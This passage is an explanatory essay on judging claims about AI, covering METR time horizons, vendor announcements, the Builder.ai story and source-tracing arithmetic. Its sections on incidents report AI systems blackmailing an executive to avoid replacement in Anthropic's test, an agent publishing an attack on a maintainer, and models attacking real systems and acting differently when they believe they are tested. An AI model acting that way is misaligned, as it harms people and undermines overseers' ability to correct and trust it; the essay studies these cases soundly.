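Lawsen replaced the token-limit explanation with another, that models stop early to keep their answers short. One model's output gave "to avoid making this too long" as the reason for stopping. He also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle and reported "very high accuracy", but didn't say how many times he had tried. This shows that the models could reproduce a method found in many textbooks, but not that they could follow it for hundreds of moves without a mistake,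 which is what Apple had tested.

The reply was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is less than twice the boat's capacity. A three-person boat can therefore take at most five pairs across. Apple's team had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, and had marked models as failing when they didn't solve these impossible puzzles.

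Including impossible puzzles is a real flaw, but it matters less than it seems to, because the models also did badly on solvable ones. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

Four months later, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) cited the joke as serious criticism in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They copied its withdrawn formula for the case where models rewrite the whole list at every step, which gives about 325,000 tokens for 8 discs. Their own models worked on up to 8 discs with a limit of 30,000 tokens and never ran out. The researchers noticed that the models had used fewer tokens than the formula predicted, but in reporting this they credited the formula to Apple's team, who hadn't proposed it.

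Their experiment is still useful evidence against the joke's main argument. They let models make one move at a time and see the result, so no model had to write out a long list, yet performance collapsed even earlier. But they ran each test only once and used models that were already ageing.

Lawrence Chan of METR raised a serious objection to the Apple paper. He argued that a model with a simple tool for running code can solve the 15-disc puzzle instantly, and questioned why anyone should judge AI by what a model does without its tools. Marcus concluded that the paper was basically correct. It probably described accurately how those models handled long puzzles, but later results count against it as a verdict on whether language models can reason. Marcus ended by quoting an engineer's remark that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems", but less than a year later they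 were solving problems that no human had solved.

### What METR's graph measures

METR's best-known graph plots each AI model's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon is a length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model's horizon is four hours, METR estimates that it would succeed at half of the tasks that take such a person four hours.

To calculate it, METR put together about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. It paid professionals to do many of them and recorded their times, and it estimated the times for the rest. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as

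chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ]

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2 whatever *b* is. With a horizon of four hours and *b* = 1, the model would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is one hour in this example. It comes from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks can change it. Suppose a new model does better on very long tasks and the same on short ones. The best fit might then be a flatter curve with *h* = 5 hours and *b* = 0.8, and the 80% horizon would fall from 60 minutes to 53, even though the model hasn't become worse at tasks of any length.

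In January 2026 a main author of the original paper published a note on the limitations of METR's time horizon, because many people were overstating the precision of the numbers and drawing conclusions that the evidence didn't support. People often misread the horizon as the length of time a model can work alone. When models succeed, they usually finish much faster than a person would, so a model with a four-hour horizon may have run for only a few minutes. A model can also run for days and produce nothing useful.

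Some readers also mistake the graph for a measure of how many jobs AI can do. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an employer can hand over every task shorter than four hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

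The graph is also weak evidence about other kinds of work. When METR applied the method to other domains, horizons in mathematics were similar, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a four-hour horizon in software corresponds to a horizon of between two and six minutes for this kind of computer use.

The numbers are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note, it was unclear whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. When a post celebrates one model for beating another by 10%, the difference is therefore noise, even though comparisons between models are slightly more precise than the individual figures.

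### Disputes over the tasks and the human times

METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could make the selection unrepresentative. The tasks are also neater than ordinary work: they are well defined, need little knowledge of an existing project, and can usually be marked by a program. AI companies train their models on tasks like these, so the results probably overstate the models' abilities. In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test based on paid programming jobs, the price of a job should roughly reflect how long it takes an engineer, but it didn't predict whether a model would succeed, and the METR author still doesn't know why.

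The human times also depend on judgement. METR's professionals were skilled, but the best engineers at AI companies would be faster, and using their times would make every horizon shorter. METR also left out people who tried a task and failed, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. When several people succeeded, METR used the geometric mean of their times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Using ordinary averages would have raised METR's figures by about 25%.

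The author's main defence is that the trend in horizons matters more than their level. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times the length of the shortest, and horizons had doubled every six to seven months over several years. If all the human times were 25% too low, every point on the graph would rise by the same proportion, so the slope wouldn't change and any forecast date would move by about two months. An error of a factor of two would move the date by one doubling time, or six to seven months.

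This works if the error is the same for all tasks. But METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated, not measured. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. That is a serious gap, because horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, doubling about every three and a half months, or about twice as fast as the long-run trend.

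Forecasts that extend the graph depend on further assumptions. A straight-line extrapolation in the original paper reached tasks of one working month in 2030. The AI Futures Project's model includes a number for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, about which the graph contains little information. Changing that number alone moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

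By January 2026, METR had too few tasks longer than two hours to test new models properly, which is why the interval for Opus 4.5 was so wide. It planned to add more, but longer tasks alone would not make clear what a three-year horizon means. A person on a three-year project gets feedback and works with colleagues, and METR had no tasks that involved going back and forth with a human. By August, even the AI Futures Project had stopped relying on time horizons alone. The graph is still good evidence that progress was fast up to 2025, but it is a poor guide to how capable the newest models are.

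### Results that only the developer can reproduce

In spring 2026, Anthropic described a model called Mythos that it had decided not to release publicly, partly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. One critic complained that commentators were treating such announcements as fact rather than as advertising. The critic's main example was Rob Wiblin, who also criticized the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail. Wiblin had told his audience that Anthropic's previous model could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a damaging attack 1% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos.

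Both numbers came from Anthropic, but Wiblin left out the conditions, as happened in the imaginary Pilot-4 example. Anthropic had tested the models on an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's important defences. Nearly all of Mythos's successes relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the model fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. Outsiders couldn't rerun the test, but they could have read all this in Anthropic's report.

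Wiblin also suggested that Mythos would probably push Anthropic's yearly revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't explain where the estimate came from. The critic suspected that Anthropic was advertising a model that wasn't ready to sell.

One person replied that the critic had been much stricter with claims that AI is powerful than with claims that it is limited, although confident predictions about the limits of language models have a poor record. The same person doubted the advertising theory because Anthropic calls its product dangerous and admits to training errors that outsiders would have struggled to discover, and companies don't usually promote a product that way. That is a fair point about honesty, but a company can report its results honestly and still choose which test to put first. The critic's complaint about Wiblin's use of the 72% figure holds whether or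 not the advertising theory is right.

Evidence from outside Anthropic has since supported part of the claim. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked at newly disclosed security flaws. For cURL and OpenSSL, which much of the internet relies on, most of the increase in 2026 came from flaws whose reports credited AI. For Firefox, AI accounted for only a small share. Severe flaws increased less than minor ones, and databases of flaws that attackers have used grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws. AI was clearly finding real flaws in important software by then, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss Anthropic's announcement as hype. But these counts include every AI tool, not only Mythos, and the 72% measured building attacks, which is harder than finding flaws.

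Outsiders can check a mathematical proof that an AI company publishes, but they can't tell how often its model failed. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. It is unclear whether that figure includes failed attempts. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that Astra had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems OpenAI had tried.

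OpenAI was more open about this in October, when it released results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had worked on about 4,000, a success rate of 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. Counting only the 63% of results that OpenAI considered full solutions lowers the rate to about 6%. Of the 372 results, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't see how much the wording of the question helped the model with the other 362.

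## Claims about company conduct and AI incidents

Outsiders can check a published proof, but they mostly depend on people with a stake in the answer to learn what a company did for its customers or what a model did during a test. Like the traced statistics, the cases here can't show how often such stories are wrong, and one of the stories turned out to be about as serious as it sounded.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

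Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, promised to make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza. Customers dealt with an AI assistant called Natasha. Investors once valued the company at $1.5 billion, but it became insolvent in May 2025, and within weeks news sites reported that 700 engineers in India had really been doing Natasha's work.

Orosz (2025) reports in *The Pulse #137* that the Financial Times traced the story to a post on X by a crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. A finance writer then shared it with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn. The X post was presumably the one that Startuppedia, an Indian site about startups, attributes to Bernhard Engelbrecht, the founder of Ebern Finance.

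Engelbrecht had only asserted that the 700 engineers wrote the code, but as the claim spread, it was presented as better established. The German technology site heise online kept the word *Allegation* in its headline. International Business Times' *AI Startup Backed by Microsoft Revealed to Be 700 Indian Employees* relied on the Times of India, while 80 Level's *Builder.ai's AI Companion Natasha Was Actually Indian Workers, Now Bankrupt* cited Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Xataka On's *Builder.ai Promised to Revolutionize Programming With AI* said that "investigators found" only human programmers behind the product, but then quoted Engelbrecht. The blog Crooks and Liars (2025) wrote that Builder.ai "now admits" it, but the Business Today extract directly below mentions no admission and also quotes Engelbrecht.

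Counting these articles as separate sources would have ignored the correlation between them. In *Builder.ai Collapses*, a June 2025 thread on the forum Hacker News, the moderator spent half an hour looking for the evidence and found only a LinkedIn post.

Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, had repeated the story. He then interviewed several former employees and published a correction on 12 June. They told him that about 15 engineers, most of them in Britain, had built a code generator for Natasha using OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Separately, outsourcing firms in countries including Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine and India supplied between 500 and 1,000 developers, who built apps for customers. Orosz thinks the 700 figure probably came from this workforce. That is plausible, but he cites no document containing the number.

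The former employees feared the story would damage their careers, which gave them a reason to defend their work. But in April 2024, a year before it collapsed, the company had shown the code generator on video, and Orosz was contradicting his own newsletter.

Orosz's correction rebuts some versions of the story better than others. Mashable said in its headline that the company's chatbots were human employees. Orosz points out that a person might need 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request for code, and that by 2024 anyone trying to fake an AI would have found it easier to use a real one. MSN said in its headline that Builder.ai had used the engineers for coding work that it marketed as AI-powered. The point about speed doesn't rebut that version, because a customer who waits weeks for a finished app can't tell from the delay who wrote it.

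*AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy*, a 2019 Wall Street Journal story, reported that current and former employees of Engineer.ai, as Builder.ai was then called, said it overstated its AI to attract customers and investors. An extract on the technology site Slashdot adds that human engineers in India and elsewhere did most of the work. However, one person in the Hacker News thread found that the company's website told customers that Natasha would choose a human developer to customise their code. Builder.ai may well have oversold its automation, especially in 2019, but it later had a working AI product, and there is no good evidence that it hid 700 people behind a chatbot.

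The separate allegations about Builder.ai's accounts are much better supported. The Financial Times, as Orosz quotes it, reported that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and its 2023 sales from $180 million to about $45 million, a reduction of about three quarters in each case. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) drew on documents showing that Builder.ai and an Indian social media company had billed each other for roughly equal amounts between 2021 and 2024. US prosecutors had asked for the company's financial records before it collapsed, according to Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025).

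The Hacker News moderator suspected that the "lurid" claim about the engineers had spread because it was attached to the "boring" one about sales. That seems right, since people who had just read that a company faked its revenue would readily believe that it faked its product. A reader who learns that the 700 engineers never impersonated an AI might easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the press had invented the whole scandal.

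The two claims were still mixed together months later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. One entry, *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities* (OECD, 2025), is based on articles from 1 September. According to its AI-generated summary, the company relied "on human labor instead of AI". Two of the three articles listed have headlines about 700 Indian coders posing as AI, while the third is mostly about the overstated sales. The page carries a warning not to present its contents as the OECD's official view, but a policy analyst could easily cite it as "OECD, 2025".

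### The agent that attacked a programmer

The next case began with public events. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, believed the account was an AI agent and rejected the code. The account then posted a link to a blog article that named him and accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Willison (2026) wrote at the time, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the account later apologized but kept submitting code to other projects.

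The rejected code, the replies and the attack were all public, but outsiders could not see the instructions behind them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh wrote that an agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack, and he called it the first case of its kind outside a laboratory. The security expert Bruce Schneier repeated that summary in *Malicious AI* (2026). The first reader to comment objected that nobody could know whether the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

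Willison thought the attack looked like something an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for setting up AI agents, might do unprompted, but he added that an owner could easily tell an agent to do it. If both are about equally likely to produce such a post, the post is almost no evidence of which happened. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had gone viral weeks earlier, gave some further reason for doubt. It contained a lot of human activity posing as impressive AI behaviour, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

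Some sceptics also went beyond the evidence. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* reasonably called it irresponsible to take the story at face value, but also guessed that a human had probably been involved. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* described the agent as "likely prompted by its operator", which was as much a guess as Shambaugh's claim that it acted "autonomously".

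The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and, according to The Shamblog, described the agent as a social experiment. This confirms that a person set up the agent, but not who decided on the attack, because an operator who had ordered it would have a reason to blame the software. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the agent had switched between models from several providers, so no single company had a full record, and that the operator deleted the machine it ran on, so much of the agent's log is probably gone. A careful writer can say that an account run with AI software published an attack on Shambaugh, and that outsiders don't know how much a human directed it.

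On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident, with a headline that stated as fact that an AI agent had published the attack. The article attributed to Shambaugh's blog several remarks he had never written, including one about how hard it will become to tell human intent from machine output. Shambaugh said that Ars Technica hadn't contacted him.

Ars Technica took the article down the same day. Its editor, Ken Fisher, apologised for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, took full responsibility. He said in a statement that Aftermath published that he had been sick and hurrying, and hadn't compared the quotations in his notes with the blog. 404 Media reports that the false quotations came from a ChatGPT paraphrase. Ars Technica later dismissed him, according to Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica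 Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (2026).

A simple check would have exposed these quotations, as it would have exposed the references to papers that don't exist. Shambaugh's post was public and a page long, so anyone could have searched it for the words, and Edwards reported on AI for a living. The retraction concerned what Shambaugh had said, but someone who heard only that Ars Technica had withdrawn its story about a rogue agent could wrongly infer that the attack never took place.

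### Claude's blackmail

Shambaugh wrote that his experience raised concerns about AI agents carrying out blackmail threats. Many people had that fear because of an experiment Anthropic described in 2025. Anthropic had reported in the system card for its Claude 4 models that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in a simulation. It then ran a larger test on 16 models from several companies, which produced the 96% figure.

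Each model played Alex, an AI that monitors email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. Its assigned goal was to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared the new outlook. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair. Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times on each model and counted how often the model used the affair to threaten Kyle. It also ran a version in which Alex had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities.

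| Model | Blackmail rate with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail rate with only a threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

The 96% therefore refers to two models, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in one version of one scenario. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 90% to 98%, but that covers only repetitions of the same prompt, not how either model would behave with other emails or a different job.

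Anthropic said openly that it had built the scenario to produce blackmail. Its researchers kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off the alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. Anthropic wrote that models generally preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when they had any, and that it knew of no such misbehaviour in real use.

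A short version such as "Claude blackmails people 96% of the time" leaves all of this out, along with the fact that a competitor's model did the same. Anthropic's presentation made some of this context easier to lose. The first chart in its write-up shows only five models, all with rates of 79% or more. Readers had to scroll to the full chart to find the four models with rates of 15% or less.

Another result in the write-up shows how much the rate depends on wording. In 500 further runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. The model stated that it was in a test in 64.8% of the runs, and blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of those. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4%, and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those. In the rest it didn't commit itself. Anthropic suggests that its tests may therefore understate how badly models would behave in more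 realistic settings. But the same figures imply that adding the question cut the total blackmail rate from at least 86% to between 16% and 30%, depending on how often the model blackmailed Kyle in the runs where it didn't commit itself.

### Lessons from the chimpanzees

The best-known criticism of this kind of research came from twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement about this work ended after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously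 prompting the signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI researchers also rely too much on anecdotes. Their example is a widely repeated story in which GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who tell the story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which couldn't do it itself.

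They also object that many studies lack proper controls. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and reported that it could hide its abilities. The result is just as consistent with the model simply following instructions. Another study counted unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to cheat, although the model may just have played badly.

According to Summerfield and colleagues, the field also lacks a clear theory of what would count as evidence of scheming, and it often exaggerates what its results mean. They object in particular to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply that models have beliefs and desires. Anthropic's blackmail study, for example, described models as willing to take harmful actions intentionally. If a model is only playing a role when it makes threats, the threats are weak evidence of what it would do in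 other settings.

Some of this criticism applies less to the blackmail study. It reported rates for 16 models instead of one striking transcript, and it had a control. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflicting goal, no model blackmailed anyone. Claude Opus 4 had a blackmail rate of 86% even without an assigned goal, so the models weren't merely obeying one. Explicitly telling the model not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced the rate from 96% to 37%, so it still often did what its instructions forbade.

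The control can't rule out that the models were completing a familiar story. A prompt with an affair, a deadline and no other way out reads like the setup of a thriller, and the control removed the deadline and the motive together. Summerfield and colleagues are right that such a contrived scenario gives little idea of how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. A more informative comparison would keep the threat and the affair but give the models an honest way to object, then measure how many still chose blackmail.

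Anthropic responds to the criticism that its tests were artificial by saying it was looking for early warnings, before a model harms somebody in a real company. For this purpose, one demonstration that current safety training can fail is useful even if nobody knows how often it fails. Anthropic also released its code so that others could repeat the tests and make them more realistic. Summerfield and colleagues accept that publishing preliminary results early can be useful, and say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously. They worry that caveats get lost when other people cite the work, as happened with the 96% figure.

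Both positions seem right, and they are compatible. Anthropic could publish the warning as soon as it had one and state the conditions in the same sentence as the number.

### Models that entered real systems

Reports that AI models had broken into real companies were true, but some people who followed AI news would have been inclined to dismiss them. By late 2026, these readers had already seen a literature search reported as a mathematical breakthrough and a staged test reported as a crime statistic.

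Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

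*Lessons from a Chimp* was written by people who had worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reported a separate incident from one of its own tests, in which a Claude model acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The test had run with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the incident caused no harm.

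The Indian Express called Google's case the "first known breakout by Google's AI". "Breakout" suggests that the model forced its way out and wanted to be free. In Anthropic's four cases, the connection was already open, and the models were carrying out tasks that people had set, in places where they should have stopped. Nothing in Anthropic's account supports the idea that they wanted to be free.

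Correcting the headline still leaves a more troubling finding. The models might have attacked because they believed the scenario was a simulation, so the institute replayed it and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate didn't fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic itself called the conduct in the institute's test "a severe form of dishonesty", which is harsher wording than many headlines used.

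These claims were also more credible because of who made them. A company has little to gain by announcing that its own testing went wrong, and a government institute had records of a different incident. Wanting to make its products sound powerful might lead an AI company to boast about a benchmark, but it is a poor explanation for admitting to a configuration mistake that affected outsiders.

The disclosures don't show how often such incidents happen, because readers would also need to know how many tests ran without trouble. Some of the tests also removed protections that customers' versions have. Still, the disclosures strengthen the case for early warnings. In 2025 Anthropic could say it knew of no real case of the behaviour in its blackmail study. The 2026 incidents, though not blackmail, showed that a model could act harmfully towards real people during a task its testers considered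 safe.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Outsiders can't judge that decision as they could the incidents above, because in those cases the organisations with the logs described what was in them.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged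 open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts.

OpenAI would probably deny punishing people for raising concerns whether or not it had done so, and dismissed employees would probably contest their dismissal in either case. The two general statements are therefore little evidence for either side. Korbak's remark about METR is stronger evidence, because it is specific and METR would know at least what it had received.

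The accounts may contradict each other less than they seem to. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something that matters for safety. The dispute would then be about whether the rule was reasonable and whether the company applied it equally to everyone. To settle it, an outsider would need the messages, the policy in force when the researchers sent them, and records of how OpenAI had treated similar cases. A court or regulator might obtain these, but a journalist usually can't.

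The headlines "OpenAI fires researchers for raising safety concerns" and "OpenAI fires researchers for leaking" each present one side's explanation as fact. A fair report would state the dismissals as fact and attribute each explanation to the people who gave it. It might read, "OpenAI has fired three safety researchers. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. They deny this, and one says the complaint concerned contact with an outside evaluator." This is about as long as a headline and its first line. The report should also include a date, so that anyone who repeats it later knows to look for new evidence first.

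## How to detect a claim that rests on too little

Outsiders could have caught many of the errors in the traced cases with a date filter, a word search or an email, even though they can't read OpenAI's internal messages. The steps below start with the wording of a claim and end with a probability, and a reader can often stop before the last step.

1. Write the claim as one sentence that could turn out to be false, including the model version, the task, the success rate and the date. "Pilot-4 fixes most bugs" becomes "In March, a test version of Pilot-4 repaired 31 of 50 short programs within ten tries each." If the post doesn't give a detail, leave a blank.
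2. Find the earliest appearance. Follow links backwards, sort search results by date, and search for any odd phrase or wrong number, because people who copy a claim usually copy its mistakes.
3. Open the primary source and look for the claim in it. If it isn't there, the claim has no known source until another document turns up.
4. Compare the wording, the denominator and the conditions. In the traced cases, "found" a solution had turned into "solved" a problem, and 5% of all organisations had turned into 5% of pilots.
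5. Group the reports by the document or witness they lead back to, and count the groups.
6. For each origin, ask whether that person could have seen the log, spreadsheet or contract, and what they gain if people believe them. Praise from famous economists couldn't show that a materials laboratory's records were real.
7. Set a probability, and write it down with the date and the reasons.

### Eight posts about one test

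Suppose eight posts say that Heron, an unreleased model from an imaginary company called Tarn, passed a test in which it had to break into a copy of a corporate network without help. Ines, a policy analyst, has to decide whether to warn her colleagues. Before reading the posts, she gave the claim a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks an independent report of a pass is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

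If she counts eight independent reports, she multiplies the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561. That gives odds of 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But when she follows the links, five posts lead to a contractor who says he saw the result, and three lead to a news story quoting an unnamed person at Tarn. With two independent origins, she multiplies the odds by 3², or 9, which gives odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

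The unnamed person may have heard about the test from the contractor. If so, the news story adds less, and Ines might count it as half an independent report by giving it a ratio of 1.73, the square root of 3. The odds are then 3 × 1.73 / 9, or about 0.58 to 1, which is a probability of 37%.

Even a fairly small chance that an insider is copying someone else can make their report much weaker evidence. Suppose an independent insider would report a pass with a probability of 60% if it happened and 20% if it didn't, a ratio of 3. If there is one chance in four that the insider is only repeating the contractor's report of a pass, the probabilities become 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.70 and 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.40, and the ratio falls to 1.75.

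The table shows how the answer changes with her other assumptions. A partly dependent second origin always counts as half a report.

| Prior and likelihood ratio | One origin | Two, partly dependent | Two, independent | Eight, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, ratio 3 | 25% | 37% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 2%, ratio 3 | 6% | 10% | 16% | 99.3% |
| 30%, ratio 3 | 56% | 69% | 79% | 99.96% |
| 10%, ratio 2 | 18% | 24% | 31% | 96.6% |
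| 10%, ratio 5 | 36% | 55% | 74% | 99.998% |

Anyone who counts the eight reports as separate evidence will end up nearly certain of the claim, whatever they believed before. If the reports come from only one or two origins, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior and the quality of each report, so Ines should spend her time on those. If she gets Tarn's test report, she will mostly not need this arithmetic. A log showing that an engineer gave Heron the passwords would show that the claim is false, no matter how many people had posted it.

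### When to stop

A check is worth making only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a false warning would waste 20 hours of Ines's colleagues' time, and ignoring a true one would waste 60. If the warning has a 37% chance of being true, sending it would waste an expected 0.63 × 20, or 12.6 hours, and staying silent would waste an expected 0.37 × 60, or 22.2 hours. So she should send it if she can't learn more. A check that settled the question would save an expected 12.6 hours, so it is worth at most that much effort. She should call the reporter and ask whether the source is the contractor, but she shouldn't spend a month on it.

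Double counting also removes the motive to check. If she had counted eight independent reports, the expected time lost to a false warning would have been under two minutes, and even a phone call would have seemed like a waste of time.

### Lateral reading

Some of the best evidence that this kind of checking works comes from research on *lateral reading*, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to see what other sources say about whoever is behind it. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge websites. One task compared a page from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American pediatricians, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that split from it. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. The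 historians often thought both were reliable, and most students preferred the College.

The fact-checkers also reached their answers faster, because they opened new tabs almost at once while the others mostly read down the page. But they checked facts for a living, so the comparison can't show that lateral reading alone made the difference. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg et al., 2022) later tested the method in a trial with 499 American high school students. Those who had six lessons in it improved more than similar students in ordinary classes.

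*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combines the results of 49 experiments on media literacy lessons. The lessons raised people's resistance to false claims by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, which would move a typical person past about 73% of an untaught group. The effect on belief in false claims was smaller, at 0.27 standard deviations. The experiments tested many kinds of lesson, so these averages are only a rough guide to the effect of teaching lateral reading.

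Lateral reading has a limit when applied to claims about AI. It shows whether an organisation is generally reliable. A reader who looked up MIT would have trusted the 95% figure more, but would still have needed to open the report and read the chart to check it.

### What software catches

Checking every citation by hand is slow, so several teams have tested whether language models can do it. Most teams report an *F1 score*, which is high only if a checker finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

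Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sorted citation errors into nine types, such as a wrong number, a reversed finding or a claim broader than the source supports. They gave eight models 1,453 citations, each with the passage it should rest on. The models scored between 90% and 97% at telling correct citations from wrong ones, but at best 60% at naming the type of error. They scored between 28% and 53% on overgeneralised claims, such as a finding about one model presented as a finding about AI in general.

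The 97% is probably too high. It should be the average of two scores, one for correct citations and one for wrong ones, but Liu and colleagues also report that no model scored above 86% on the correct ones. Even a perfect score on the wrong ones would give an average of only 93%. The researchers also created most of the wrong citations by altering accurate sentences, and such errors may be easier to spot than those in published papers.

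Real citations seem much harder to check than prepared claims. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, trained a small model that scored 87% on a prepared set of scientific claims. On 222 citations from leading journals, none of their systems scored above 53%, and none reached 30% on citations that misstated their source. The study used models from 2025, so current ones may do better.

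Tests with planted errors give more encouraging results. In *SCIENTIST CREW*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) built a team of AI agents that writes and checks papers. The researchers changed five citations in a finished paper to point to the wrong source and exaggerated six claims. The checking agents flagged all eleven errors in each of three runs, with no false alarms on untouched citations and two on untouched claims. With only five planted miscitations, however, the true detection rate for miscitations could still be as low as about 50%.

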